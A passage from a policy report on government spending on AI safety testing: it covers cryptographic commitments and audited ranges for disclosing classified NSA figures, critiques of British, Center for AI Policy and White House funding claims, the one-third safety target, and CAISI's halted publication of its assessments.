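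Certification makes false claims harder, but it can't replace missing records. If the NSA kept no logs of machine time, the auditor should either confirm a range wide enough to cover every plausible share or refuse to confirm any range. Because a refusal would itself be informative, an agency might resist the arrangement unless a law required the auditor to report every year.

A statement from GAO would be more convincing than one from the NSA's own inspector general, but GAO would first need a firm right to see the records.

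### Sealing a figure now and opening it later

Cryptography can help with the narrower problem of an agency changing its figures later. An agency that spent $60 million on tests in 2026 might claim in 2031 that it spent $600 million. If it had published a cryptographic commitment to its spending figure in 2026, it could not pass off the new figure as the one it recorded then.

*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox. Once someone puts a message inside, nobody else can read it, and not even its owner can change it. Opening the box later proves what the original message was.

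One common way to make such a box uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string, or to find two inputs that give the same one. The agency takes the amount, x, and a long random number, r, and calculates:

**c = H(x, r)**

An agency could use the amount it spent, x, and a random number, r, to calculate a cryptographic commitment, c. It publishes c and keeps x and r secret. Years later it publishes x and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches c, the agency has not changed the amount.

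Without the random number, an adversary could discover the amount by trying every possibility. Rounded to the nearest million, there are only 10,000 possible amounts up to $10 billion, and a computer could check them all against the published string in less than a second. A long enough random number makes that search infeasible.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system of this kind for American court orders that let investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects do not find out, and then forget to unseal them. Under the proposal, judges, investigators and companies would post commitments to their actions on a permanent public record. The public would know that an order existed without knowing its contents, and could ask for it once the seal expired. The paper lists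 public spending among other possible uses. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, makes a related proposal for secret laws.

The court system would also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else. The NSA could use one to prove today that its sealed figure was between $100 million and $1 billion, then reveal the figure itself in 2031. Frankle and colleagues tested their methods at the scale of the federal courts, which have about 900 judges, so one agency's yearly figure would probably not require too much computing.

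But a commitment cannot show that the figure was true when the agency sealed it. If the NSA spent $60 million but sealed a figure of $600 million, it could reveal that figure in 2031 and every calculation would check out. A zero-knowledge proof would have the same flaw, because it would rely on the false figure. As Frankle and colleagues acknowledge, technology alone cannot ensure that records match real events.

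An agency could also cheat without breaking the mathematics. It might publish one commitment to $60 million and another to $600 million, then open whichever suited it. It might lose the random number needed to open the commitment, or claim to. It might also open the right amount but redefine "testing" to include other work. A law could prevent most of this by allowing only one commitment a year, requiring the agency to seal its definition along with the amount, setting a date for opening the commitment, and storing a copy of the contents with another institution.

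Commitments would be most useful when paired with an auditor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how AI companies could publish commitments and open them to a regulator. The NSA could likewise publish a commitment and open it to GAO, which would immediately compare the amount with the agency's records. The public would wait until 2031 for the exact figure, but would then know it was the figure GAO had checked.

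### Comparing the options

An adversary can combine anything a government publishes with stolen documents and reports from spies. Tenet called this combined knowledge a mosaic, to which even a harmless-looking figure might add a piece. The options for publication therefore differ in how much detail they reveal to everyone and how much readers have to trust the agency.

| Option | What the public learns | What an adversary learns | Whom readers must trust |
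|---|---|---|---|
| Wide band | Rough scale of spending | The same, plus a close estimate if spending crosses an edge | The agency |
| Exact figure after five years | Past spending | The same, including when a programme began | The agency |
| Merged line | Combined cost of several activities | The same, with little sign of which activity grew | The agency |
| Published tags | Spending by purpose | The same, including new priorities | The officials who assign the tags |
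| Certified range | Rough scale, checked by an outsider | The same as for a wide band | The auditor, and the agency's records |
| Sealed figure | Nothing until it is opened, then the exact amount | The same | The agency, for the truth of the figure |

A certified range is the most useful option for the NSA's tests. The public would learn whether the agency spends millions, hundreds of millions or billions, and an adversary would gain little from knowing that. Adding a sealed figure would take little effort, but the public would learn nothing from that figure alone for years.

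No government seems to have proposed any of these measures specifically for spending on AI testing. The closest American measure is the House intelligence committee's fiscal 2027 authorization bill. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and bar agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees. Those changes could help cleared legislators learn what the tests cost, but they would not require the NSA to publish even a range.

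## Does opacity make claims of investment less credible?

Governments and campaigners make claims about AI spending even when nobody has audited the figures. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain had put more money into AI safety than any other country. In September 2024 an American advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, argued that the United States had committed far less than its peers. In July 2026 the White House pledged more than $5 billion for AI in science, the same week its science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

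The same five questions help to test each claim:

| Question | UK, 2023 | Center for AI Policy, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money is it? | The British government's | Five governments' | More than 15 US agencies' |
| Which years does it cover? | Not stated | "FY24/25" for the US, several years for others | Not stated |
| Is it new? | Announced in April, repeated in June and October | Already announced | Partly drawn from existing agencies |
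| Is it promised or paid? | A commitment, later called an investment | Promised | Promised |
| What does it include? | Building and adopting AI as well as safety | Safety institutes only | Using AI for science |

### Britain's £100 million

The British government committed the money in April 2023, according to its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce was a new team working on large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described the team's job as accelerating the country's capability in such models, and the headline said it would help "build and adopt" safe AI. Engadget's *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI* reported that the team would develop globally competitive AI and work with industry to make it safer.

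By June, Sunak was describing the whole £100 million as safety money. In the *PM London Tech Week speech* (UK government, 2023), he spoke of "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". In October, he said in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that Britain had "already invested" the £100 million. The amount was the same each time, but a commitment with several purposes was now being described as a completed investment in safety.

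The taskforce had probably not paid out £100 million by the October speech, so "invested" more likely meant "set aside". Ian Hogarth became its chairman in June, and the taskforce would have had to spend about £25 million a month from then to use up the money. A team that was still hiring could do that only through very large purchases, such as computers.

Sunak also needed figures for other countries to show that Britain spent more than any of them, and he gave none. The United States spread its safety research over several agencies and published no total, and some of the research may have been secret. The same was probably true of China.

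He may still have been right. At Engadget's exchange rate, £100 million was about $124.5 million. The rough estimate from the OECD's grant data put public funding for safety research in 2019 at $72 million across eight countries and the European Union. If Britain spent the whole sum on safety in one year, it could well have spent more than any other country. If it spread the money over two years and used half of it to build and adopt AI, it spent about $31 million a year on safety, and the United States could easily have spent more.

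The October speech also promised a separate £100 million to speed up the use of AI in finding treatments for incurable diseases. A researcher searching the speech for AI funding would find two identical amounts and would have to read both passages to avoid counting medical research as AI safety.

### America and its peers

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compares the announced budgets of safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. The American institute, which later became CAISI, had the smallest budget, at most $10 million for "FY24/25". France and Japan had not announced budgets for their institutes.

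Much of the gap comes from comparing periods of different lengths. Canada's 2024 budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$37 million at the time. That is nearly four times the American figure, but it averages only about $7 million a year. The Center for AI Policy acknowledges the problem and describes the American funding as "middling at best" on a yearly basis, which is a much weaker finding than the "far less" in the title.

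The yearly comparison also involves some guesswork. The European Union did not say how long its initial budget would last, so the center assumed five years. If the money was for three years, the yearly figure would be two-thirds higher. The period for the American figure, "FY24/25", is also unclear. FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the total should be $20 million if the label means both years.

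The center also argues that American spending on safety is small relative to the country's investment in AI. But it compares a public institute's budget with private investment, and companies pay for safety work too. A fairer ratio would compare public safety spending with public AI spending, or include private money in both amounts. The center's practical concern, which does not depend on the ratio, is that an institute with too little money may be unable to develop reliable tests, and that opponents of mandatory testing can then argue that the methods are not ready.

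The press report that the NSA is spending billions on testing would not change the ranking of the institutes, because the NSA is not one of them. It could change the broader claim about national spending on AI safety. If the NSA spends $2 billion and 3.5 percent of that, or $70 million, goes to testing for harm, the United States would spend $80 million including CAISI's $10 million. That is about the same as the yearly budget of Britain's AISI. If the share were 10 percent, the U.S. total would be $210 million, more than two and a half times AISI's budget.

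That comparison is incomplete because it includes American secret spending but leaves out whatever GCHQ spends. The report also concerns 2026, two years after the center's analysis. But the NSA had announced its AI Security Center in 2023, so published institute budgets probably understated American spending in 2024 too.

### Why $5 billion for science is not AI safety spending

The White House's pledge is for the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), lists the research problems agencies will work on, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of parts for nuclear weapons.

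None of the listed problems is about finding or reducing harm from AI systems. The closest are projects that may make people safer by using AI against other dangers, such as one to detect biological threats early. Some teams will presumably test their models before relying on them, so a small part of the $5 billion might count as spending on evaluation, but the White House gives no amount for it.

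The White House did not present the pledge as AI safety spending, so it has not made a false claim about safety. But others may cite "$5 billion for AI" as evidence that the government takes the risks seriously. The pledge is 500 times CAISI's appropriation, so mistakenly counting even a few percent of it as safety spending would make the national total far too high.

It is also hard to tell how much of the $5 billion is additional money for science. The White House does not say which years the total covers or how much would come from each agency. Agencies will contribute datasets and research facilities as well as grants. If the total includes a value for data the government already owns, that part will not fund new research. The total might also include $293 million that the Energy Department had offered in March. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*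 (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, told a House committee the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies.

An announcement can overstate the change in funding, as one scientist's experience shows. Farren Isaacs, who designs genomes at Yale, was trying to renew a federal grant when he learned in January that the programme behind it was ending. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that he then won Genesis money for related work that uses AI. If both grants were worth $1 million, the Genesis total would include his $1 million, but his laboratory would have no more funding than before.

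Cuts to whole agencies could also offset a new pledge. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the NSF received about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and that the president requested $4.0 billion for 2027. That $4.8 billion cut would be almost as large as the entire Genesis pledge. Congress may reject the cut, and it may cover a different period from the pledge, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net change in funding. Finding out whether science is gaining money requires comparing total research spending before and after the pledge.

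### The one-third target

Some researchers want governments to commit to a share of spending instead of an amount. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

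A share has the advantage of growing with the field. If a government doubles its spending on AI research, it also has to double its spending on safety research to stay on target. But a third is a judgement about priorities, not the cost of planned projects, and a small field might struggle to spend so much well. The target would have required $1.2 billion for safety in 2019, based on the OECD's count of public AI research, or about 17 times the rough estimate of $72 million.

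Checking the target requires two amounts:

**share = safety research ÷ all AI research**

Suppose a government openly spends $1 billion on AI research, of which $100 million is for safety. It also has a secret AI research programme. If it disclosed that the secret programme cost $1 billion but not how much of that went to safety, safety's share of all AI research spending could be anywhere from 5 to 55 percent. If it instead disclosed that the programme spent $400 million on safety but not its total cost, total safety spending would be known exactly, but its share would still be uncertain. The table assumes that the secret programme could cost up to $5 billion.

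| What stays secret | Safety research | All AI research | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the secret programme is for safety | $100 million to $1.1 billion | $2 billion | 5% to 55% |
| The secret programme's total cost | $500 million | $1.4 billion to $6 billion | 8% to 36% |

In both rows the government might be meeting the target or missing it badly. Secrecy matters less when the hidden programme is known to be small. If it cost $200 million, the share could not exceed 25 percent ($300 million of $1.2 billion), even if all of the hidden money went to safety. Outsiders could then conclude, without seeing any secret details, that the government had missed the target.

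A government can also reach the target without spending more on safety. If it spends $50 million on safety out of $300 million for AI research, its share is 17 percent. Cutting the total to $150 million while keeping safety spending the same would raise the share to a third. The government could also raise the share without changing any spending, by moving other projects out of the "AI research" category.

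The $5 billion Genesis pledge would raise the safety target by about $1.7 billion if using AI to study cancer counts as AI research, but not if it counts as cancer research. "Safety and ethical use" can also be broader than spending to reduce harm, depending on what a funder counts as ethics. A checkable target would need a fixed list of what counts as AI research and what counts as safety and ethical use, along with published ranges for the secret amounts.

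### Does openness raise trust?

Research gives only limited support to the idea that people trust a government more when it publishes more about its spending. None of the studies below concerns AI or classified budgets, so their evidence is indirect.

In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran a similar series of three experiments in each of two countries, the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers suggested that national culture explained the difference, but the countries differ in many other ways, and comparing only two countries cannot separate the effect of culture from the effects of those other differences.

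*25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 187 studies published from 1990 to 2015. It found more consistent evidence that transparency improves financial management and reduces corruption than that it increases trust. This is a good reason to publish spending figures even if they do not increase public trust.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what a government reveals. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Openly describing the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased trust. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust in health authorities.

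In *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Buell, Porter and Norton (2021) studied people in Boston who used a city app to report problems such as potholes. Users who received photographs of city workers dealing with their requests went on to submit 60 percent more requests a month. The study measured use of a service, however, not trust. Residents can also see a repaired road for themselves, while few people could judge a test of an AI model.

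*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) bears on the idea of publishing a spending range. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. However, readers might react differently to a range of $100 million to $1 billion, which is far wider than those in most official statistics.

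Trust in a government is also different from the credibility of its claims. Suppose the NSA published an audited figure of $60 million for testing after the press had reported billions. People might trust the agency less because they had expected more, but they would have much better reason to believe the figure. The experiments mostly measure how people feel about a government or its information, so they do not establish whether openness makes a spending claim more likely to be true.

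### How secrecy affects belief

The effect of secrecy on credibility depends on how easily a government can make a false claim. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government spends heavily on AI safety, and that a government that does so would say so 90 percent of the time. If nobody can check, a government that doesn't spend heavily might still claim to 60 percent of the time. Hearing the claim should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 60 percent. If an auditor were certain to check, and the government would therefore make a false claim only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

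The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an unverifiable claim is weak evidence even from a government that usually tells the truth. The same reasoning applies to unnamed officials who tell a journalist that an agency spends billions. They may be right, but they would face few consequences for exaggerating.

Silence about spending is hard to interpret, but the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that it usually suggests bad news when disclosure is easy and others can verify it. Suppose each agency spends $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion on testing. Those that spend $1 billion publish their figures to get the credit. Readers then assume that any silent agency spends less, so those that spend $100 million publish too. Only those that spend $10 million have nothing to gain by publishing.

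The NSA would say nothing about its spending whether it was $10 million or $1 billion, so in its case silence is not evidence of neglect. Secrecy can therefore make a government look less committed to safety than it is, which may have happened in the Center for AI Policy's comparison. Secrecy also protects the questions in classified tests.

But secrecy can also shield waste from criticism. Some administration officials thought the June 2026 executive order on classified testing gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. If they were right, the government may be paying twice for some of the same tests. Alternatively, the classified tests may examine dangers that CAISI could not study as effectively. An outsider would need both a description of the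 tests and their cost to tell the difference.

### When the results are secret too

The week after President Trump signed the order, the Hindustan Times article reported, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies.

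CAISI's appropriation stayed the same when the published findings stopped, so anyone judging the government's effort by the budget alone would have thought nothing had changed.

Tests may still benefit the public when the results are secret. If CAISI finds that a model can help someone break into a bank and privately warns the developer, the developer can fix the problem before release. Secrecy might even help for a while, since a detailed account of the weakness could guide an attacker. But outsiders would have no independent results to compare with the company's claims about its model, and other researchers could not build on the work.

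They also could not find faults in the tests. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods measure only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way. A reader could spot this weakness from the full method, but not from a budget figure or a statement that the model had passed.

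Some British results are still public because the companies have published them. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These listings are better evidence of useful work than AISI's larger budget, because they record problems the testers found. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that it reported privately or that the companies left out.

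The White House also had not released its voluntary framework for testing advanced models by September 2026, the month after completing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell which tests a spending figure is meant to cover, or whether the government later narrows those tests to save money.

Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. By November, the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, according to two former officials quoted by the Associated Press. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the office more attention and perhaps more money. CAISI's budget could then grow while the public still saw none of its results, so a larger appropriation would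 be poor evidence that independent testing had improved.
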